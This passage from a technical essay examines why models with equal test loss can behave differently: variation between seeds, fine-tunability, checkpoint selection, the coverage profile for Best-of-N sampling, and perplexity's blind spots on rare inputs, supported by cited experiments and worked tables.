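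The equation also implies that the spread cannot exceed the excess loss, so models with a small excess loss cannot disagree much on average. They can still disagree greatly after rare prefixes, because those prefixes have little weight in this average, as in any KL over the data.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web text from August 2026 to limit overlap with the models' training data. The table shows some of their results for copies of the same model that differ only in their seed, from three open families: Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi. Loss and spread are in nats per byte, and the last column assumes that the lowest possible loss on this text is 0.334.

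| Family | Parameters | Average loss | Spread | Share of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.588 | 0.030 | 12% |
| DataDecide (trained on C4 web text) | 76 million | 0.688 | 0.034 | 9% |
| DataDecide (trained on C4 web text) | 1.28 billion | 0.510 | 0.021 | 12% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14% |

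Unlike the two coin models, these copies share most of their error, so changing the seed leaves most of a model's errors on ordinary text unchanged.

The spread falls with the number of parameters N roughly as N^(−γ). The exponent γ is 0.138 for Pythia, about 0.15 to 0.16 for DataDecide and 0.200 for Delphi. It is 0.118 for pairs of similar-sized models from two generations of Qwen, which differ in more than their seed. Halving the spread takes 32 times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.200 and about 150 times as many at 0.138. The error that the copies share falls faster, with exponents between 0.24 and 0.33, so the part that varies between copies makes up a growing share of the remaining error. Only the exponents for the shared error depend on the estimated floor.

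The Pythia figure also depends on which copies count as having similar losses. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded copies whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for their size. In a separate check that included all available copies, the exponent was 0.169 instead of 0.138. For Pythia's tokens, the cut-off is about 0.047 nats per token, which is thirteen times the variation between seeds in Sengupta's experiment, so the losses of these copies are only loosely similar.

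The disagreement is large per document. Our conversion gives a spread of about 0.08 nats per token for the largest Delphi models. The KL between two individual copies is roughly twice the spread, or about 160 nats over 1,024 tokens. If Delphi's power law continued to a trillion parameters, two copies would still be about 65 nats apart. These models are therefore not examples of ε-non-identifiability for any small ε.

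#### Specialised text and hard tokens

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues came closest to testing rare inputs by comparing models on specialised text: chess games, folk tunes in letter notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and mathematical proofs for the proof checker Lean. The spread on such text can be several times higher than on web text, though it still falls roughly as a power of model size. Nobody counted how often such text occurs in the training data, so the result is only indirect evidence that models disagree more on unfamiliar text.

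Much better models could still disagree in this way with little effect on the KL divergence between them. Suppose chess notation made up one token in 10,000 and two models were 0.5 nats apart on each of those tokens. This would add only 0.00005 nats per token to their KL divergence, about a seventieth of the variation between Sengupta's seeds.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also sorted tokens by how uncertain another model, OLMo-7B, was about them. As Pythia models grew, the spread fell more slowly on the most uncertain tokens, so those tokens accounted for a growing share of it. Uncertainty doesn't measure rarity either, since the first word of a sentence is hard to predict even in ordinary text.

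#### When the copies part ways

Pythia copies diverge sharply within the first 2,000 steps, but this does not determine their final disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models that shared their initial weights and the first part of training, then received the remaining data in different orders. Sharing the first half of training removed about 63% of the spread that fully independent copies would have. By the same fitted law, sharing the first 2.5% would remove only about 17%.

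Random data order can therefore produce most of the disagreement even when the copies share the same initial weights. Different initial weights can also produce most of it on their own, since changing the data order as well added only about 4% to the spread.

The researchers also rewarded disagreement during training. The models disagreed more, but each got worse, which largely cancelled the gain from pooling them. Extra disagreement on ordinary text therefore raises loss. The model constructed to fail at in-context learning avoided this increase because it differed from the data distribution only after very rare prompts.

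### Where loss predicts performance

Loss is often a good guide to a language model's abilities, which suggests that models with the same loss do not usually behave very differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same dataset, tokeniser and architecture. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese, covering general knowledge, reading, common sense, examinations and school mathematics.

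On each set, models of different sizes fell on the same curve of performance against loss, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. In the main experiment, which followed three models through training, the rank correlation between loss and performance ranged from −0.80 to −0.996. The correlation was weakest on two examination sets, where all models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. Published curves for Meta's LLaMA models showed the same pattern, except early in the training of the largest one.

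Du and colleagues acknowledge some of the result's limits. They point out that the probability of a right answer depends on the loss on that answer, while the pre-training loss is an average over all documents. If the training data contain nothing like the question, other factors such as model size may matter. They also did not study different optimisers. In the *Nexus* experiment, changing only the optimiser considerably raised accuracy on school mathematics problems at nearly the same loss.

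*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that a model's loss on one body of text predicts its loss on another through a shifted power law, and that the choice of pre-training data affects this relationship most. Two models trained on different data can therefore have the same loss on one text and different losses on another. But when Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

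In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models on the Pile, varying the model size, amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. The loss on a sample of the Pile predicted, almost linearly, the loss on a separate collection of code in various programming languages, which lies outside the main training distribution. This counts against the idea that models with equal loss usually diverge on unfamiliar text. However, the Pile contains some code, and an average over many programs is weak evidence about any particular rare prompt.

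Models with equal loss can also differ greatly in accuracy even when the two measures are highly correlated across many models. Suppose accuracy rises by 60 points as loss falls across its full range, while the accuracy of models with the same loss has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models are spread evenly along the range, the correlation between loss and accuracy is about −0.99. Within a narrow band of losses, over which the trend accounts for only 3 points, the correlation is about −0.40. The trend is the same in both cases, but within the band most of the variation in accuracy is unrelated to loss.

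Two models with equal accuracy can also give different answers. If each answers 70% of questions correctly and they make their mistakes on entirely different questions, exactly one of them is right on 60% of the questions. Benchmark scores can follow the loss closely even when the models' answers differ on many prompts.

### Equal loss, different results after fine-tuning

Pre-training loss is a less reliable predictor of how well a model learns something new. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Python code, this loss did not reliably predict the loss after fine-tuning, although it had predicted their loss on other programming languages without fine-tuning.

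Fine-tunability depends on a model's parameters and not only on its distribution, so it does not fit the definition of ε-non-identifiability. Reizinger and colleagues therefore treat it as a case of parameter non-identifiability.

#### The experiment by Liu and colleagues

Reizinger and colleagues support this case with a 2022 experiment by Liu and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes separately. On their random-grammar text, the networks had almost the same pre-training loss, but accuracy on a task about sentence structure rose with size from 40.4% to 50.5%. Reizinger and colleagues instead describe the experiment as putting a small Transformer inside a larger one without changing its function, and report a 10% difference in accuracy after fine-tuning.

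Those accuracies come from linear probes, not from fine-tuning. A linear probe leaves the network unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its internal representations. Liu and colleagues also used the embedding to compare how flat the networks' solutions were. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Flatness is hard to compare between networks of different sizes, so they treated each small network as a large one with duplicated weights that computes the same function. By this measure, the larger networks were flatter. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent keeps drifting towards flatter solutions after it reaches the minimum loss.

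In another, more direct comparison, they trained one network normally and a second of the same size with an extra objective that made its representations less useful for the later tasks. They also tested a lookup table that used the exact word probabilities as its representation. The lowest possible loss was 3.196.

| Source of the representation | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
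|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. The ordinary network must therefore have learned something useful that a linear classifier cannot easily recover from the probabilities. Ordinary training did not find the adversarial network's solution, so this network, like the one in the toy-language experiment, shows only that a worse solution exists at nearly the same loss.

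#### Evidence from 2026

Later studies found similar effects in autoregressive models trained with ordinary methods. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-2-1B (about a billion parameters) that differ only in weight decay. The standard setting of 0.1 gave a pre-training loss of 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but noticeably better results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Across the whole study, however, lower loss still tended to go with better results.

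*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) connects such differences with flatness. In its experiments, a method that explicitly seeks flat solutions, higher peak learning rates, and shorter final periods of learning-rate decay each improved the balance between learning a new task and forgetting old ones, even though they did not always lower the pre-training loss. Using the explicit method briefly late in training also reduced forgetting in OLMo-2-1B. The paper still treats flatness as a proxy, and leaves open which measure would best predict how well a model responds to further training.

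In both studies the researchers changed the training method. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) comes closer to testing whether chance alone can produce such differences. It covers 278 models that differ only in the seeds for their initial weights and data order. After fine-tuning on the same task, their accuracy on inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Most of the models, including many that failed to generalise, had learned the fine-tuning examples, so a test on similar examples would not have revealed the difference.

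Pre-training loss explained little of the variation in accuracy. Among models whose final losses lay within a 5% band, accuracy still varied by a factor of 7.2, and its correlation with loss was −0.41, so loss explained about 17% of the variance. That band is wide for ε-non-identifiability. At a loss of 2.6 nats per token, it would span 0.13 nats, about 36 times the variation between Sengupta's seeds. But the differences in accuracy persisted when the researchers matched the losses as closely as they could.

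To check whether chance during fine-tuning was responsible, they also fine-tuned seven of the pre-trained models 14 times each, with the data in different orders. Models that had done very well, well or badly mostly did so again, and only those near the boundary between groups varied much. The pre-training seed therefore had a lasting effect on what the models could learn later.

A loss measured closer to the intended use is more informative about output quality, but the strength of the relationship varies. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuning runs within groups that share a base model, dataset and recipe. In these groups, lower validation loss went with higher judged quality on customer tasks, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88.

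## Choosing between models by their loss

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different steps. Developers often keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. If models with similar losses can behave differently, developers who select this way may choose badly, and several experiments suggest that they sometimes do.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave an accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower, on average, than keeping the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers worked better than choosing by loss, but they could not establish that it beat keeping the last checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that selecting by loss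 would have lowered the success rate of models fine-tuned as agents by 2.1 to 6.7 points. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after one pass through the data, while success on tasks peaked at the third pass or later.

Loss can also mislead developers choosing a pre-trained model to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning but more than 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning. They did not see this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 1-billion-parameter models in pairs. It finds that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is a misleading guide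 to which of two models will do better after fine-tuning.

### The coverage profile

When a user can check answers automatically, for example by running tests on a program, they can draw N responses from a model and keep the best, a method called Best-of-N. The model then needs to give good responses a probability of at least roughly 1/N. Raising that probability much further brings little benefit.

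Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure suited to this use, the coverage profile:

Cov_N(p||q) = the probability, over prompts x and responses y drawn from p, that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

This is the share of the data's responses to which the model q assigns at most 1/N of their true probability. A lower value means better coverage.

The condition is the same as ln(p/q) ≥ ln N. The coverage profile therefore describes the upper tail of the log ratio, and KL is the mean of the same log ratio. Two models can have equal means and different tails. Suppose a problem has a common solution, with probability 0.99 under p, and a rare one, with probability 0.01:

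| | Data p | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the common solution | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.937 |
| Probability of the rare solution | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.063 |
| KL from p, in nats | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Cov_N at N = 100 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Chance that 100 responses include the rare solution | 63% | 1% | 99.9% |

Model 1 underestimates the probability of the rare solution a hundredfold, and model 2 overestimates it about sixfold, but their test losses are the same. If only the rare solution passes the user's check, 100 attempts will almost always include a passing one with model 2 and almost never with model 1.

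Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is sufficient for Best-of-N. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M·ln(1/η) attempts bring the expected score within Cov_M + η of the expected score of a single response from p. For M = 100 and η = 0.01, that is about 920 attempts. Coverage is also necessary in the worst case. Suppose the check accepts only the responses to which q gives at most 1/(2N) of their true probability. Then N attempts with q find an acceptable response at most half as often as a single draw from p, so the shortfall is at least half of Cov_2N.

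### What a small KL guarantees about coverage

A small KL limits how bad coverage can be. For N above e ≈ 2.718,

Cov_N(p||q) ≤ KL(p||q) / ln(N/e)

To see why, let r be the ratio p/q for a response. If every response has positive probability under p, the average of 1/r over draws from p is exactly 1, so KL is also the average of ln r − 1 + 1/r. This expression is never negative and increases with r for r > 1. Responses with r ≥ N therefore contribute at least Cov_N · (ln N − 1) to the KL, and no other response can cancel this.

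With a KL of 0.1 nats and N = 100, the bound is 0.1/3.605, or about 2.8%. This means that q assigns a hundredth or less of the true probability to at most 2.8% of the data's responses. A much tighter bound is not possible from KL alone. For model 1 in the table, the formula gives 1.004%, and the true value is 1%.

The bound is weak for long responses because it uses the KL of the whole response. A KL of 3.7 nats, equivalent to the variation between Sengupta's seeds, gives a bound of 102% for N = 100, which is no restriction. To guarantee a coverage value of at most 10%, N would have to be about 3 × 10¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³² for responses twice as long.

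Better training cannot always keep the KL of long sequences small. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with one adjustable parameter. For any method that selects a member of this family from n examples of H tokens each, there is a data distribution in the family for which the KL is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter.

### Why maximum likelihood can do better than its loss suggests

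Coverage can still be good when the KL is large or even infinite. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that rarely lands heads. Minimising the loss on a set of tosses gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of heads, which is the share of those tosses that landed heads.

Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.001. A sample of 1,000 tosses contains no heads with probability 0.37. The estimate is then zero, and the KL is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an outcome that can occur. The error affects only one toss in a thousand, so Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is. With 10,000 tosses, the sample contains at least five heads about 97% of the time. The estimate is then at least half the true value, and Cov_N is zero for every N above 2. KL depends heavily on how small a probability the model gives an unseen outcome, whereas coverage measures only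 how often such outcomes occur.

Their main theorem extends this to much larger families of models. Suppose p belongs to the family and training finds the member q with the highest likelihood on n examples. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_N(p||q) ≤ constant × ( F/ln N + C_N )

Both terms depend on K(α), the number of models needed to approximate every member of the family to within α in the log-probability of every response:

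- F is the smallest value of ln K(α)/n + α over all positive α. It reflects the difficulty of learning fine distinctions between models.
- C_N is [ln K(c·ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n, where c is a small constant. It covers cases like the unseen heads, and it requires only coarse distinctions.

The first term shrinks as N grows, so severe underestimates become rare sooner than mild ones. The corresponding bound on KL multiplies F by the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q in the family, and this logarithm can grow in proportion to the length of the response. The theorem avoids this factor. For a simple family with a fixed number of parameters, the coverage bound depends only on the logarithm of the length. If responses lengthen from a thousand tokens to a million, the logarithm of the length doubles, while the lower bound on KL rises a thousandfold.

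The proof uses the fact that a model with bad coverage loses a lot of likelihood on the training set. Suppose a model has a Cov_N of 5% at N = 100, and there are 10,000 training examples. On about 500 of them, the model's probability will be at least 100 times lower than p's. Each of these lowers its log-likelihood relative to p by at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, for a total of at least 2,300 nats. The model may assign higher probability than p to the other examples, but its probabilities must sum to one, and by our calculation this gain will almost never exceed about 500 nats. Its likelihood is therefore far below that of p, so maximum likelihood will not select it. A larger family gives more models a chance to do well by luck, so the theorem has to account for the number of models.

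This is a substantial reply to the worry that loss guarantees little. A trained model may give most of the data's responses a reasonable probability even when its excess loss is too large for the KL bound to be useful. However, the theorem assumes that some model in the family equals p and that training finds the exact maximum, and neither is likely to be true of a real language model. Chen and colleagues also found that when a simple type of autoregressive model is trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method, coverage can worsen in proportion to length. Dividing each update by a measure of the gradient's size removes this dependence.

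One experiment tested the effect of length with small Transformers trained to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, the hard graphs, half of the layers offered two choices, and the right one depended on a rule too hard for the model to learn. The KL at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of layers, but coverage did not change. If a model guesses at every choice in a hard graph, its KL on that graph is 2.8 nats with 8 layers and 8.3 nats with 24, but the hard graphs add 5% to Cov_N at N = 10 in both cases.

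### When coverage worsens as KL improves

In another experiment with graphs, coverage worsened while KL improved. Each graph had eight intermediate layers, two of which offered a choice between an even and an odd node, so there were four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the training paths went through the node whose parity matched the layer's, and in the other 10% they went through the opposite node. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

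KL fell throughout the 50,000 training steps, but coverage was best around the middle, when the model gave both rules a reasonable probability. Coverage then worsened as the model increasingly followed the majority rule. For large N, coverage predicted success over N attempts better than KL did.

An idealised calculation of our own explains the result. Compare a model that follows each rule half the time with one that follows the majority rule 90% of the time, when neither can tell which kind of graph it has:

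| | Rules followed equally | Majority rule followed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the data, in nats | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Cov_N at N = 8 | 0 | 10% |
| Success with one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success within eight attempts | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The second model predicts better and is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer. Choosing the model with lower loss is worse only for a user who can check several attempts.

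#### Selecting by tournament

Like KL, coverage depends on the unknown probabilities under p, so developers cannot measure it directly. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between the candidate models. It compares each candidate with every other by counting the held-out examples to which the other model assigns at least N times the candidate's probability. A candidate's score is its highest count, and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

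In the table of two models with equal KL, model 2 gives the rare solution 630 times the probability that model 1 does. With N = 100, model 1 therefore scores about 1%. Model 2 scores zero, because model 1 gives every solution less than twice the probability that model 2 does. The tournament selects model 2, which has the lower score, although the losses are tied. In the graph experiment, the tournament found checkpoints with higher success over many attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

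Chen and colleagues prove that the winner's coverage is nearly as good as the best candidate's, although the bound compares the winner at a larger N with the best candidate at a smaller N. For instance, the winner's coverage at N = 1,000,000 is at most a constant times the sum of the best candidate's coverage at N = 100, a term of 0.01, and a sampling error that shrinks with more held-out data. None of the candidates has to equal p, but if they all badly underestimate the probability of the same response, comparing them cannot reveal the error.

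#### Coverage before reinforcement learning

Coverage also matters for reinforcement learning, which has to sample a successful response before it can reward one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that when only full success earned a reward, models that were too unlikely to produce a target quotation did not learn it at all.

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, changed fine-tuning to preserve coverage. At each step, their method skips the training examples whose loss has fallen most since training began. In a small graph task, ordinary fine-tuning gave the lowest loss and the best accuracy on a single attempt, but the methods that skipped examples succeeded more often within eight attempts. They then fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on mathematics and code. Success within 16 attempts, which they used as a measurable stand-in for coverage,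 improved in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark.

The table shows their results on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, for three fine-tuning datasets.

| Dataset and method | One attempt, before reinforcement learning | 16 attempts, before | One attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, ordinary | 53.0% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| BigCode, TailSFT | 51.4% | 78.8% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder, ordinary | 55.4% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
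| Magicoder, TailSFT | 54.6% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, ordinary | 58.3% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| OpenCodeInstruct, TailSFT | 55.8% | 82.4% | 76.3% |

On all three datasets, the model that was worse on a single attempt before reinforcement learning was better afterwards. In two comparisons on mathematics, TailSFT was also the better model after reinforcement learning. However, good initial coverage may not last. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that Best-of-N always samples from the original model, whereas the model's coverage changes during reinforcement learning.

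Held-out loss is still useful. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama3-8B runs, benchmark scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Held-out loss and success over many attempts were better predictors, raising the explained share by up to 50 points. Training for eight passes over the fine-tuning data instead of two gave higher scores at first but lower scores after reinforcement learning, and the rise in held-out loss was an early sign of this. The agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also kept improving while their loss rose. Loss may therefore be a poor guide to immediate success but a better guide to how well a model will respond to further training.

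### A wrong answer with low perplexity

Test loss is an average over many inputs, so rare inputs have little effect on it. It also averages over the tokens within each input, and Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that this can hide an error even on the input where it occurs.

One result concerns a copying task, in which the prompt is a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and the model must reproduce the string. Suppose a Transformer correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, with an average loss at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model gives each correct bit of the infinite string a probability of 1, its average loss on the wrongly copied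 strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof relies on a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). If two texts of equal length end in the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities after them are nearly the same. The threshold for this fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the text, so changing one bit of a long enough string always stays below it. Given the changed string, the model therefore copies the original and gets exactly one bit wrong.

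Suppose the model gives each bit it outputs a probability of 0.99. Its average loss on the original string is 0.0101 nats per bit. In a changed string of 1,000 bits, the loss on one bit is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats, which raises the average to only 0.0146. With 100,000 bits, the average rises by less than 0.0001. Comparing the output with the input would reveal the mistake at once, but the average loss would not.

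The theorem has several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and its position information stays within a bounded range however long the text is. Veličković and colleagues note that this includes the widely used rotary encoding.
- The model always outputs its most likely token.
- No log-probability falls below some fixed limit, so one error cannot have an unlimited cost.
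- The string is long enough, and the required length for a given model may be very large.

The theorem's loss also differs slightly from ordinary test loss, because it scores each bit after the model's own previous output instead of after the correct bits. This probably matters little, since the two contexts differ in at most one bit.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small Transformer and Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, using strings of zeros and the same strings with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the text too early. Pasten and colleagues gave a range of models a string of 190 zeros, then changed a randomly chosen zero. The predicted next token never changed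 in 100 trials per model. Scaling attention by the logarithm of the text's length made models noticeably more sensitive, so a different architecture may reduce the problem.

The theorem concerns one model on two inputs, whereas ε-non-identifiability concerns two distributions that may differ on the same input. It still matters for near-equivalence because a tester who supplies a rare input directly can miss a fault unless they also check the answer or the loss on the tokens that matter.

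### When the less accurate model has the lower perplexity

Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Veličković and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, always giving its chosen answer the same probability c. If its accuracy is a, its average loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The table applies the formula to three illustrative models. The last column gives the loss each would have if its confidence equalled its accuracy.

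| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss, in nats | Loss with matching confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 | 0.423 |
| C | 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.325 |

Model A has the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. B's confident mistakes add heavily to its loss, and it would need an accuracy above 89.3% to have a lower loss than A. C is the most accurate, but its low confidence raises its loss above A's.

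The last column suggests a remedy for this simple case. Adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out questions would put the losses in the right order, with C first. But an adjustment made on familiar questions may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

An experiment on parity supports the same conclusion. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so choosing by loss would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.

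### Coverage and rare prompts

Coverage cannot replace loss as a test of how models complete rare prompts, partly because moderate errors do not affect it, even on common prompts. In the construction for in-context learning, "French" overtakes "Polish" as the top answer when the probability of "Polish" falls from 0.6 to 0.44. This is a ratio of only 1.36, so the change adds nothing to Cov_N for any N of 2 or more. A user who can check ten sampled answers will still find "Polish" among them 99.7% of the time.

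The other reason is that coverage, like KL, weights each prompt by its frequency in the data. A prompt with a probability of one in a billion can add at most 10⁻⁹ to Cov_N, even if the model never answers it correctly. A tournament helps only if the prompt appears in the held-out examples. Chen and colleagues assume that prompts have the same distribution in training and in later use, and note that a mismatch would add a factor to their guarantees. For a user who always enters this one prompt, the factor is a billion. Guaranteeing a coverage value of at most 1% on it would require an overall value of at most 10⁻¹¹. With N = 100, the KL bound could establish this only for a model within about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats of the data.
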